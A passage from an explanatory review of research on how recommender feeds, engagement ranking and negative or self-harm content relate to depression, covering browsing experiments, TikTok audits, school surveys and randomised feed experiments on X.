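This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers lowered people's mood only by showing them negative pages, which could have affected later browsing for reasons other than mood. A person who has read about a murder may want to know whether the police caught the killer, however she feels. To isolate the effect of mood, an experiment would have to lower it by unrelated means, such as sad music or a frustrating puzzle, and then record what people read.

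The groups were also not properly randomised. Kelly and Sharot advertised the two conditions in identical words and ran them within 35 minutes of each other, so participants couldn't choose between them and the groups should have been similar. A bigger concern is that the researchers left out 37 of the 139 people who completed the study because their free browsing produced too little text. If the negative pages led some people to watch videos instead of reading, leaving them out would make the remaining groups less comparable.

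The effect of content on mood is easier to believe because it was large, immediate and consistent with other research. Petrova (2026) reports that happier content can have the opposite effect. In the experiment she describes in *Brief exposure to uplifting YouTube clips eases depressive feelings*, a few minutes of hopeful, goal-oriented videos temporarily reduced feelings of depression and increased motivation.

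Neither experiment shows that content causes clinical depression. Kelly and Sharot suggest that repeated changes in mood could eventually affect symptoms, but that depends on whether people recover between sessions. If they do, upsetting articles could repeatedly lower their mood for a short time without causing depression.

### Labels that warn readers

Kelly and Sharot's fourth study tested whether people would avoid negative pages if they knew in advance how the pages might make them feel. In its first part, 109 people saw three Google searches, each with three real results (one positive, one neutral and one negative). About half of the participants also saw a scale beside each result, running from "feel better" to "feel worse". Those who saw the scale chose fewer negative pages, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

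In the second part, 200 new participants all saw the labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24%, and reported feeling better after viewing more positive pages. Because there was no unlabelled group for comparison, this result cannot show that the labels improved anyone's mood. People who already felt better may have picked the positive pages, and reading that a page would cheer them up may have influenced how they said they felt.

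Still, the first part suggests that people who read negative pages do not always want to feel bad. Some may not know what a page will be like until they open it. If so, a recommender that treats clicks as preferences would learn from choices users might not have made with better information. Kelly and Sharot do not recommend labelling pages by mood alone, because unpleasant information can be valuable. A smoker who avoids a page about lung cancer may feel better that afternoon but miss a reason to quit.

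### A year of phone screens

Many studies of social media and depression measure how much people use it rather than what they see. Psychiatric News (2025) describes one by Jason Nagata and colleagues, who found that children with higher-than-average use as tweens had greater depression the following year. That order is useful evidence, but hours of use could reflect lost sleep, bullying or upsetting posts. Another study, summarised in epocrates' *Content, not screen time, tied to depression* (2026), found that what people saw in their feeds was related to depressive symptoms even after the researchers accounted for screen time.

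For *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026) used software to capture the phone screens of 145 American adults every five seconds during use for up to a year, producing 111 million screenshots. Participants completed questionnaires on depression and anxiety about every two weeks. A neural network scored each screenshot for valence (negative to positive) and arousal (calm to exciting).

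Such data let researchers compare people with each other and each person with their own average. Kelly and colleagues found that people who generally saw more negative content were not more depressed than other people. But when someone saw more negative content than their own average, their next depression score tended to be higher than usual, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 60 for each additional unit of negativity.

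Comparing people with themselves over time rules out fixed traits and histories, such as a pessimistic temperament or a difficult childhood, as explanations for changes in their mood, but it does not rule out events in their lives. The screenshots covered messages and email as well as feeds, so a breakup could fill the screen with unhappy messages and raise the depression score at the same time.

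It is also unclear whether the content came before the symptoms. Kelly and colleagues describe the content as predicting later symptoms because each questionnaire came after the screenshots, but the questionnaire asks how people have felt over the past week or two. If someone became depressed on Monday, looked at gloomy posts on Wednesday and answered on Friday, the data would place the posts before the symptoms, although the symptoms came first.

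The average effect was small, at about 0.03 SD of the differences between people, but individual effects varied widely, with an estimated SD of 1.74 points, nearly five times the average. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 58% of people would have higher depression scores after more negative content, and about 42% would have lower scores. Much of this spread may reflect real differences in how people react, although a linear model fitted to about 24 questionnaires per person can't describe any individual very precisely. The network's valence scores also agreed only modestly with human ratings of screenshots (0.40), and the network may miss the meaning of text, for example by scoring a plain message that a friend has died as neutral.

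Negative content was most strongly associated with depression when it was also calm. The Twitter audit, however, found that engagement ranking increased anger much more than sadness, and angry political posts are arousing, not calm. If the association is causal, the content that ranking most clearly promotes may not be the content most closely linked to depression. A feed ranked by watch time might have a different effect if people linger on quiet, sad videos.

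### What unhappy people choose

Low mood could lead people towards negative content, away from it, or towards a different kind of content. Psychologists long assumed that people use entertainment to restore a comfortable mood, which is the main idea of mood management theory. If so, a sad person would be expected to choose a comedy.

Gong, Huskey and colleagues (2023) tested this in three experiments in which people chose between pieces of media. Participants preferred negative and arousing content, and their mood did not affect their choices in the way the theory predicts. A UC Davis article on "rage bait" (posts designed to make people angry) goes further, reporting that people seem to prefer such material more the worse they feel. This result surprised Richard Huskey, who studies media and the brain at UC Davis. It would help explain doomscrolling, the habit of reading one piece of bad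 news after another.

To analyse the choices, the researchers used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a race between two options. The person gathers noisy evidence about them until it reaches a threshold for one. Two quantities matter most: the drift rate *v*, which is how strongly the person's preference pulls towards an option, and the threshold *a*, which is how much evidence the person needs before deciding. In the simplest version, if someone starts with no lean either way,

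P(choosing the negative option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

The model uses decision times as well as choices, because the same choices can have different causes. If Elif has a drift rate of 0.2 and a threshold of 1, she chooses the negative option about 60% of the time. Farid has a weaker preference (a drift rate of 0.1) and is more cautious (a threshold of 2), so he chooses it equally often but takes four times as long. This distinction matters when studying depression, because unusual slowness can itself be a symptom.

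More recent research applies the model to mental health. *How to Hack Media Choices to Improve Mental Health* (Russell, 2026) reports that, in Huskey's work with college students, lonely students tended to choose media likely to make them feel worse, whereas depressed or anxious students tended to choose media that might help. The preprint *Using the Drift Diffusion Model to Examine Relationships* reports matching results in more detail. Participants preferred negative entertainment overall, and lonelier participants preferred it more strongly. Those with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety preferred calmer media than healthy participants did.

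These findings describe preferences, so the claim that the choices would make people feel better or worse is a prediction. They also concern entertainment, and someone who enjoys horror films may still avoid news about wars. But they cast doubt on the idea that depressed people seek out whatever is most negative. A depressed person may choose a slow, sad song because it is slow, and a researcher who measures only valence would conclude that the person wanted to be sad.

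A preference for calm could also explain part of the phone-screen result, in which calm, negative content went with more severe symptoms. People may have chosen such content because they already felt low. But the evidence for this is mixed. Kelly and colleagues looked at arousal separately and found no clear tendency for people's screens to be calmer when they were more depressed.

Distress can also lead people to consume more news and so become more distressed, according to a 2019 study by Thompson and colleagues, cited by Pal and colleagues. Other people apparently respond to distress by turning away from news. *Impact of a Long Lockdown on Mental Health*, a two-wave survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, found higher anxiety both among people who saw more news about the virus and among those with a stronger aversion to news. People who used more "infotainment", which mixes news with entertainment,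 tended to have lower anxiety.

If some anxious people seek out news while others avoid it, these opposite responses will partly cancel out in the average correlation between news reading and anxiety. The correlation could then be weak even if distress strongly affects what people read. It could also be weak even if news harms one group, because the people it upsets most may be the first to stop reading it.

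Attraction to negative content is also easier for a recommender to detect than avoidance. A lonely student who keeps choosing bleak dramas gives the system clear evidence of a preference, but when an anxious reader closes the app, the system has much less evidence and may be unable to distinguish being upset from being bored or late for work.

### Depression and the pull of likes

Low mood may also change how people respond to the rewards of social media. Many laboratory studies have found that depressed people respond less than others to rewards such as small sums of money, which fits with loss of pleasure, a central symptom of depression. One might therefore expect likes to influence them less.

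In *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*, Mirea, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on Twitter. They analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 users and tested whether people posted more on the day after their posts had received more likes than usual. A user's reinforcement tendency is the strength of this link.

The study combined three datasets that measured depression differently. The first included 1,045 people who had mentioned a diagnosis on Twitter and 5,001 random users for comparison. In the second, 601 people answered a single question about how often they had felt depressed in the past four weeks. In the third, 1,089 people completed a standard depression questionnaire. In all three, depression was associated with a stronger reinforcement tendency.

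The differences were tiny. In the first dataset, posting rose by 0.030 SD after a day with 1 SD more likes per post, and by a further 0.013 SD for users who had disclosed a diagnosis. In the third, people generally posted slightly less after a day with more likes. This drop was smaller for those with more symptoms, so "more reinforced by likes" can mean only that someone's posting fell less. Based on the published averages, only someone more than about 2 SD above the mean for depression would have posted more.

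Chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern in three such different samples, especially as Mirea and colleagues had registered their plan for the third in advance. But the association in the second sample disappeared when the researchers used the full range of answers instead of splitting people into two groups. Retweets, another kind of reward, were clearly associated with depression only in the third sample.

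The study cannot show whether greater sensitivity to likes results from depression or causes it. Someone who gets little approval offline may value it more online, but a person whose mood depends on likes may also suffer whenever a post gets none. An accompanying editorial, *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?* (Huys and Orben, 2026), suggests that the time lag in the data points towards depression coming first. This argument seems weak because the lag is between one day's likes and the next day's posts, and the researchers did not know when anyone's symptoms began.

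Huys and Orben also mention a preprint, co-written by Orben, that followed people over time and found the reverse order. Greater sensitivity to likes predicted a later decline in mental health, but poorer mental health did not predict greater sensitivity. If that result holds up, likes could be part of the cause. But a third factor, such as a stressful period at school, could produce the same pattern by increasing someone's need for approval before it causes symptoms of depression.

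Ranking also affects likes, because a post shown to more people can collect more of them. Through likes, a recommender could therefore influence how often a depressed user posts without changing how much bad news that person sees.

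## How feeds respond to users who show distress

In Kelly and Sharot's browsing studies, low mood had only a small effect on what people read, but participants chose the pages themselves. A recommender that responds to how long someone watches each video could turn a small preference for sad material into a much larger change in the feed. The size of that change depends on how strongly the recommender responds to watch time and on what else limits the topic's share of the feed.

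### A model of the feedback loop

Suppose that a topic's next share of the feed is proportional to its current share multiplied by the time the user spends on each of its videos. If *s* is the current share of videos about distress, and the user watches each of them for *d* seconds and every other video for *o* seconds, then

next share = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × o)

Grace watches each distress video for 32 seconds and each other video for 7. Suppose distress videos make up 5% of her feed, and the feed sets each category's next share in proportion to her watch time. The share of distress videos then rises to (0.05 × 32) / (0.05 × 32 + 0.95 × 7), or 19%, after one round, 52% after two and 83% after three.

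Each round multiplies the ratio of distress videos to other videos by *d* / *o*, which is about 4.6 for Grace. The share of distress videos stays at 5% for someone who watches both kinds equally long, but it exceeds half after 31 rounds for someone who watches distress videos 10% longer. In this model, if a user keeps watching one kind of video even slightly longer than the other, the feed eventually shows almost nothing else.

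In real feeds, this loop is limited because people tire of a topic and platforms mix in other material. Suppose that viewing time determines only 54% of the feed (a figure picked to fit the audit described next) and that the rest is a general mix with 5% distress videos. Grace's feed then levels off at about 45% distress videos, while the feed of the person with the 10% lean ends up below 6%. The loop still greatly changes the feed of someone who lingers on these videos, though it hardly affects people with a slight lean.

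Neither version includes a term for enjoyment. Grace may linger on a video because it comforts her, worries her or describes exactly how she feels, and the feed changes in the same way each time.

### Thirty test accounts on TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) measured how TikTok's "For You" feed responds to users who show distress. The researchers created 30 new accounts with US IP addresses and ran them from 1 to 7 January 2026, collecting 8,727 videos. On the first day, each account made two searches and watched seven videos after each search. Half the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, and the other half searched for phrases that asked for help or advice.

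The accounts then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day. GPT-4o-mini judged from a screenshot whether each video was about mental health, which took about seven seconds. What happened next depended on the account's viewing pattern:

- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest.
- Avoidant accounts skipped mental health videos and watched the others for another 25 seconds.
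- Passive accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds.

No account liked a video or followed anyone, so after the searches the viewing patterns differed only in watch time. The table gives the average share of each day's videos that the software put in each category, including the few videos that accounts watched after searching.

| Viewing pattern | First searches | About mental health | Potentially harmful |
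|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Engaged | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Passive | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Passive | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Avoidant | Help | 11% | 9% |

Viewing time affected recommendations far more than the searches did. Engaged accounts received more than twice as many mental health videos as passive ones, whichever phrases they had first searched for. TikTok has no exact equivalent of the chronological feed in the Twitter audit, so the passive accounts are the closest available baseline.

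The feedback loop was weaker than in the simple model. On the first day, after the searches, about a third of the videos in every group were on sensitive topics. Starting from that share, the simple model would take an engaged account to 70% in one round and 91% in two. In the real feeds, the share rose for several days and then levelled off. Under the model, the passive accounts' share would have stayed the same, but their share of mental health videos dropped sharply on the second day. Much of the effect of the searches therefore faded unless the account kept lingering on such videos.

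### What the first search changed

The searches mainly affected the kind of mental health content that followed. Among engaged accounts, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while the reverse was true for those that had expressed distress. Supportive videos included professional advice, coping strategies and information about crisis services.

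TikTok still showed harmful material to accounts that asked for help, and Jamie and colleagues conclude that it treats a request for help and an expression of distress as broadly the same interest. The difference between 27% and 18% suggests that it distinguishes between them to some extent, although each figure comes from only five accounts.

"Potentially harmful" is also a broad category. The most common videos in it encouraged people to diagnose themselves or showed "toxic positivity", which tells people with a real illness to cheer up. Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common but appeared under every viewing pattern. A clinician would probably worry much more about these than about a misleading list of symptoms, so the category's total is a poor measure of how dangerous a feed was.

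### How far to trust the labels

One person checked the software's labels on 100 videos. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77% for whether a video was about mental health, 65% for potential harm and 64% for potential support. The software found every mental health video in the sample, but 37% of the videos it labelled as mental health were about something else.

These mistakes matter most where mental health videos were rare. The software labelled about 25% of all videos in the audit as mental health content. If 37% of those labels were wrong, it mislabelled about 11% of the videos on other subjects. Correcting for this would lower the share of mental health videos from 45% to about 38% for engaged accounts, to between 6% and 10% for passive accounts, and to 2% or less for avoidant accounts. A check of 100 videos is too small to settle the exact figures, and the error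 rate may have differed between groups. The large gap between engaged accounts and the others would remain, but most of the mental health videos that avoidant accounts seemed to keep receiving all week could have been mislabelled.

Jamie and colleagues interpret that remaining content as a lasting effect of a single day's searches. To show this, they would have needed to compare these accounts with ones that never searched for mental health topics, since a new account may receive some of these videos anyway.

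The figures for harm are even less reliable. According to the paper's appendix, potentially harmful videos made up 22.5% of everything engaged accounts watched but 42.4% of their recommended videos. These figures can't both be right, because search videos were only about one in 21 of the videos watched, too few to explain the difference. The appendix also reports that at least 98.5% of sessions included a potentially harmful video within the first 40. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless video in ten would produce that result even if none of the videos were harmful.

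### What test accounts can't show about people

An audit account is not a real person, so it can show how a feed responds to lingering on a video, but not which people linger or how the videos affect them. The engaged accounts watched mental health videos more than four times as long as others throughout the week. Some depressed people may watch this way, but the experiments on media choice suggest that others prefer calmer or more helpful material.

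The avoidant accounts were also unrealistic, because they had to watch seven seconds of each video before the software could classify it, whereas a person can swipe away after one. Someone who wants to avoid a topic might therefore clear it from the feed faster than these accounts did. All the accounts were new, and a feed with years of history may react more slowly.

Earlier TikTok audits cited by Jamie and colleagues found that feeds can become distinctive within the first 200 videos, or five days at this audit's pace. One found that accounts registered to under-18s received harmful content at nearly the same rate as adult accounts. But another team revisited older TikTok audits and found that many results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date, so a result from January 2026 may not describe the feed now.

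Euronews (2025) reports that the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, ran test accounts on TikTok and Instagram shortly before new child safety rules took effect in July 2025. Instagram showed the accounts harmful content most often in Reels, its feed of short videos. The charity's chief executive said algorithms were still bombarding teenagers with such material "at an industrial scale". Such tests can show that a platform will recommend harmful material to an account, but estimating how many teenagers see it requires asking teenagers.

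### How pupils come across self-harm content

The largest recent survey, *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026), used answers from 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges in England, mostly collected in February and March 2025. Of the 28,797 who answered the question about self-harm content, 34.5% had come across it online in the past month. Just over half of these had seen it only once or twice, and 18.5% had seen it several times.

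The exposed pupils could give more than one answer about how they had found it:

| How the content reached them | Share of exposed pupils |
|---|---|
| It appeared in a feed or as a suggestion | 66.2% |
| It was part of unrelated content | 23.5% |
| By accident, for example through a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Someone shared it with them | 8.1% |
| They searched for it | 7.5% |
| Another way | 15.1% |

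About 23% of all the pupils who answered had seen self-harm content in a feed within a month, and few had gone looking for it, so deliberate searching probably doesn't explain most of the exposure. But the "feed" answer covers posts from friends and followed accounts as well as recommended posts from strangers, and a pupil may have lingered on related videos without thinking of this as a search. The survey therefore can't show how much of the exposure would disappear in a chronological feed.

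Pupils with more symptoms of depression were more likely to have seen the content, even if they had never looked for it. For each standard deviation (SD) of extra symptoms, the odds of having seen it only without looking for it, rather than not at all, were 1.53 times as high. For example, if 30 pupils with average symptoms had seen it this way for every 100 who had seen none, the figure would be about 46 for pupils with symptoms 1 SD above average. The odds of having found it only by searching, rather than not having seen it at all, were 2.3 times as high for each SD. These figures are adjusted for age, gender, anxiety, loneliness, bullying and several other factors.

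A feedback loop could explain this pattern, since depressed pupils may linger on sad videos and then receive more of them. Bear and colleagues suggest such a loop for pupils who came across the content in several ways, because they also saw it more often. But seeing the content may have made some pupils feel worse, and depressed pupils may spend more time online or remember such posts better. Pupils took the survey only once, and it did not measure screen time, so it can't separate these explanations.

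The survey also didn't ask what the content was. "Content about self-harm" could mean a graphic image, a news report or a video by someone who has recovered. In an earlier round of the survey, about two-thirds of pupils who had searched for such content gave reasons that could be healthy, such as looking for support or for people with similar experiences.

Children's exposure to this material seems to have changed little since British law began requiring platforms to protect them from it. The Molly Rose Foundation's 2025 survey of 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17, *Half of girls saw high risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder*, found that 49% of girls had seen, in a single week, content that the charity classed as high-risk. Pupils with low well-being were more likely to have seen it. When the charity repeated the survey in April and May 2026, nearly a year after the rules took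 effect, the figure for girls had fallen by only two percentage points (Molly Rose Foundation, 2026).

People who see self-harm content often report that it affects their mood. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* surveyed about 5,280 social media users, about 95% of whom had a history of self-harm. Of those surveyed, 35% said the content worsened their mood, 1.5% said it improved their mood, and 53% said the effect depended on how they felt at the time. These results don't describe users in general, but *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, a national survey, also found that such content worsened most people's mood and that they often came across it by accident.

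### Repetition and the "not interested" button

Surveys like these record whether someone has seen a type of post, but repetition mattered more than any single post to the young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026). The researchers spoke to 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19 between March and September 2025. Each participant brought two to ten screenshots from TikTok's "For You" page or Instagram's "Explore" page, so that they could discuss real recommendations instead of social media in general.

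Several participants described the loop in the model above without being asked about watch time. A 19-year-old said that when she felt low, she would hesitate over a few videos that matched her mood, "and then it just spirals". A 17-year-old said she was more likely to like a video about self-hatred when she felt that way herself, and that in a better mood she might scroll past it.

Participants also found that the platforms treated other reactions as interest. One 18-year-old, who had been the only trans pupil at his school, used TikTok to find other people like him. He also saw homophobic posts, because they used the same hashtags. When he commented to object, he received more of them. "TikTok doesn't know that I'm commenting because I dislike it," he said.

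Many participants used the "not interested" button, blocking and reporting, but found them slow and unreliable. According to a University of Bristol policy briefing by the same team, *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, feeds gradually returned to upsetting content.

The simple model suggests one reason why the button may work as designed and yet have little lasting effect on someone who keeps stopping at the same kind of video. A user taps the button occasionally, but every video adds to the record of watch time. Suppose one tap halves the ratio of distress videos to others. A single round in which Grace lingers as before multiplies that ratio by 4.6, so it still more than doubles overall.

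These are participants' own explanations, and none of them could see how the recommender worked. The researchers recruited a small, self-selected sample, partly through mental health groups, and did not record who had a mental illness. The interviews show that some young people experience a loop of this kind, but not how common it is or how much worse it makes them feel.

Adults with mental health conditions describe a similar loss of control. For *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 21 adults who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder, some of them self-diagnosed. Participants struggled to connect what they did on a platform with what then appeared in their feeds and how it made them feel. When asked to design something better, they wanted a way to tell the platform why they had engaged with a post. Researchers have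 also proposed re-ranking feeds for vulnerable users, but the platform would first have to determine whether a post was helping or harming the user.

### Validation and support

People often value content that others want removed. *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the Bristol interviews, reports that participants found reassurance, ideas for coping and a sense of shared experience in posts about mental health. One 18-year-old said it is easy to feel alone when you're struggling, but that even someone stuck in their room can see that other people feel the same way. Others used funny or cute videos to get through a bad day, and a 17-year-old boy said social media had distracted him during a bereavement.

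Participants also valued some upsetting news. One girl deliberately engaged with videos that raised money for families in Palestine because she hoped to help the campaigns reach more people, and she knew she would then receive more such videos. She said it was better to know about terrible events than not to, though a run of these videos could overwhelm her.

A post's effect on a user can depend on when they see it. One participant found self-harm content validating at 13. Years later the feed was still recommending it, but by then the participant found it upsetting and believed it had always been harmful. Other participants also kept getting posts about self-harm or eating disorders after they had recovered. A recommender that relies on past engagement may be slow to adjust when a user recovers, especially if posts on the old topic can still make them pause.

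A feed can also shift gradually from supportive posts to more graphic ones. One young woman enjoyed and kept engaging with a trend in which people covered old scars with tattoos. More graphic posts then began to appear, and she tapped "not interested". She had not chosen these later posts, although a log of her activity might show only a steady interest in one topic.

### Recovery posts and eating disorders

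In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok had delivered in one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 people without. Those with eating disorders received 146% more videos focused on appearance, 142% more about exercise and 335% more (over four times as many) about dieting. Part of the difference could come from what people had searched for and whom they followed.

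A later study, *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), examined 250 popular TikTok posts with recovery hashtags and found that half contained elements that could reinforce an eating disorder, such as weight comparisons or a glamorous portrayal of the illness. Many of these posts also contained encouraging material, so neither viewers nor recommenders can rely on a hashtag to identify which kind of message a post contains.

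The researchers then analysed the TikTok records of 42 people who reported a current diagnosis, mostly of anorexia. The 2024 sample had the same size and the same share of people with anorexia, so the two samples may overlap partly or completely. In a month, the average participant received 5,871 videos, including 139 with recovery hashtags and 39 with hashtags that promote eating disorders. People who received more of one kind usually received more of the other. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both counts put the participants in the same order. It was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used TikTok.

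A recommender could produce this correlation by treating recovery posts and harmful posts as one topic. Suppose Hana is recovering from an eating disorder. She watches recovery posts for 32 seconds and skips everything else, including harmful posts, after 7. If the combined topic has four recovery posts for every harmful one, her average viewing time for it is 27 seconds. In the simple model, the topic grows from 5% of her feed to 75% in three rounds, and harmful posts grow from 1% to 15%, although she skips every one. A recommender that separated the two kinds of post would show her fewer harmful posts as recovery posts increased.

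But the correlation doesn't prove that this happens, because some participants may have sought out both kinds of content, as people who are ambivalent about recovery might. Better evidence would come from test accounts used to view only recovery posts. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of this kind on Pinterest, where viewing recovery posts led the site to recommend posts that reinforce eating disorders. They also cite interviews with 17 young adults in the UK, some of whom described watching one recovery video on TikTok and then receiving a stream of harmful ones.

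Participants who received more recovery or pro-eating-disorder videos did not have noticeably more or less severe symptoms. However, with 42 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.41 or more. It would almost certainly have missed a correlation of about 0.13, which is what the browsing studies found between negative pages and symptoms.

Some people with eating disorders find these feeds useful. In interviews described in Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* (2026), many participants said they used social media to find practical recovery advice and messages about self-compassion. Others felt "bombarded" with diet and fitness advertisements after engaging with eating disorder content, and supportive spaces sometimes led them to compare themselves with other people. Advising patients to avoid all recovery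 content could therefore deprive some of help.

### An experiment with body-positive videos

Random assignment can separate a recommender's response from users' existing interests. Solheim and Wang (2024) registered a plan for such an experiment, *Social Media, Body Image, and Economic Decisions*, with 875 young women who used TikTok. Half would join the treatment group, and the rest would form two comparison groups. According to a summary of the same name by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, the treatment group would watch videos by plus-sized creators. Over eight weeks, participants would complete surveys about their body image, well-being and attitudes to others.

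*Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (2026), the registration of a follow-up study, reports in a single sentence that algorithms suggest more weight-loss content to users who show an interest in body positivity. Body-positive videos encourage people to accept their bodies as they are, so these users were receiving nearly the opposite of what interested them. The researchers have so far reported no other results about recommendations.

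If the finding comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, an earlier interest in dieting can't explain it, so it would be stronger evidence than the correlation in patients' feeds. The recommender may have learned that the two topics share an audience, or that both concern bodies and weight. The women's own behaviour could still have contributed, for example if the body-positive videos made them more likely to pause at a weight-loss video. The registration doesn't give the size of the increase, which may be anything from a few extra videos to a large part of the feed.

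The follow-up is a laboratory experiment with at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26. Solheim and Wang planned to ask them first how much they would pay to keep certain topics, such as weight loss, out of a feed. Each woman would then spend ten minutes watching real TikTok videos, which she could skip or replay, and answer questions about her mood and body image. The researchers wanted to know whether women can skip the videos they would have paid to avoid. If they can't, a recommender that treats watch time as a sign of preference will keep sending them more of those videos.

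## Turning the algorithm on or off

To find out whether ranking makes people ill, researchers need to see what happens to users when their feed's ranking changes. Sometimes a platform changes the ranking for all its users at once. Researchers can also pay volunteers to switch from one kind of feed to another.

### Instagram's ranked feed

Instagram showed the newest posts first until 2016, when it began to rank them. Mandile (2025), in *The Dark Side of Social Media*, used this switch to estimate how ranking affects mental health. The data came from LISS, a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. Mandile compared people with an Instagram account to people with accounts only on other social media, before and after the switch, and found that the ranked feed worsened teenagers' mental health.

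This is a difference-in-differences design. Suppose that teenagers' average distress score rises from 20 to 25 on Instagram and from 20 to 22 on other platforms. The smaller rise suggests that scores on Instagram would have risen by 2 points anyway, so the estimated effect of the ranked feed is 3 points.

The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ranked feed. Following the same people over time accounts for fixed differences between them, but not for differences in how fast they were changing. If the Instagram group had a larger share of girls, for example, and girls' symptoms rise more steeply in the mid-teens, that group would have got worse faster under any feed. To check for this, researchers usually compare how fast the two groups were changing in the years before the switch.

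Even perfectly parallel trends could not rule out the effects of other changes Instagram made in 2016. That August it launched Stories, photos and videos that appear separately from the main feed and disappear after 24 hours. Stories may have encouraged users to share more of their daily lives, giving others more to compare themselves with. An annual survey would pick up the effects of Stories and ranking together. To separate them, researchers would need data on app use to compare people who mostly scrolled through the feed with people who mostly watched Stories.

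Mandile tested whether teenagers had simply become more willing to admit to mental health problems, and found that this could not account for the result. The evidence instead suggested that Instagram's algorithm favoured posts that made users compare themselves unfavourably with others, as Noy and Rao's theory about envy and advertising predicts. If Mandile is right about the mechanism, ranking harmed Dutch teenagers by showing them enviable posts, which are usually cheerful, rather than more bad news.

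### Seven weeks on X

An experiment avoids the problem of parallel trends by assigning feeds at random. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted in the summer of 2023 with American X users from the polling firm YouGov's panel. X let its users choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the participants, 4,965 completed the final survey.

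About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. Of those who started with the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 did not. Of those who started with the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 did not.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in the chronological feed and in the ranked one. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked feed. The share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%, and the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes. People who switched the ranking on also became more engaged with X, by 0.14 standard deviations.

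Turning the algorithm on or off hardly changed users' well-being. On an index where higher scores mean lower well-being, people who switched it on scored 0.033 SD higher than those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched it off scored 0.010 SD higher than those who kept it on. If the algorithm had been making them unhappy, their scores should have been lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

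### What the null result can exclude

An experiment can miss a real effect because it has too few participants. Researchers therefore calculate the smallest effect that an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, measured in SDs, it is roughly

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula gives 0.16 SD for the groups of 626 and 580 people who started with the chronological feed, and 0.09 SD for the larger groups.

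Gauthier and colleagues could estimate the effects more precisely because they adjusted for how participants had felt at the start. Much of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences that existed before the experiment, and adjusting for these makes an effect easier to detect. The published estimates and p-values imply standard errors of about 0.035 and 0.021, compared with 0.058 and 0.033 without the adjustment.

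| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable effect, unadjusted | 0.16 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Smallest detectable effect, adjusted | 0.10 SD | 0.06 SD |
| Estimated change in low well-being | +0.033 SD | +0.010 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.04 to 0.10 SD | −0.03 to 0.05 SD |

Based on the confidence intervals, switching the ranking on probably did not worsen average well-being by more than 0.10 SD, and switching it off probably did not improve it by more than 0.03 SD. About 15% of participants said they hadn't mostly kept to their assigned feed. If they used the other feed throughout, the effect of actually changing feeds could be about 1.4 times the measured effect, which would raise these limits to 0.14 and 0.04 SD.

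If switching the ranking off exactly undoes the effect of switching it on, combining the two experiments would narrow the range further. The best estimate of the harm would then be almost zero, and anything above about 0.04 SD would be unlikely. But the political results are a reason to doubt this assumption, because switching the ranking on moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not move them back.

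Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this happened because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts, which then stayed in their chronological feeds. Some of the accounts people followed this way may post distressing content, so the larger experiment measures the effect of stopping ranking rather than the effect of years of ranking.

Participants in the smaller experiment had chosen the chronological feed over the default, so they may have reacted differently from people who never changed the setting. Many had probably used the ranked feed before, in which case the experiment did not capture their first exposure to it.

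An average effect close to zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. If ranking worsened the well-being of 5% of users by 0.5 SD and left everyone else unaffected, average well-being would fall by 0.025 SD, which is within both confidence intervals.

The X result need not contradict Mandile's, because an algorithm could harm teenagers on Instagram while having little effect on middle-aged users of X. The participants on X were about 50 years old on average, and the researchers asked about well-being, including life satisfaction, instead of using a depression questionnaire. People also use X mainly for text and politics, and they may compare their looks and holidays less there than on Instagram.

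### Meta's chronological feeds

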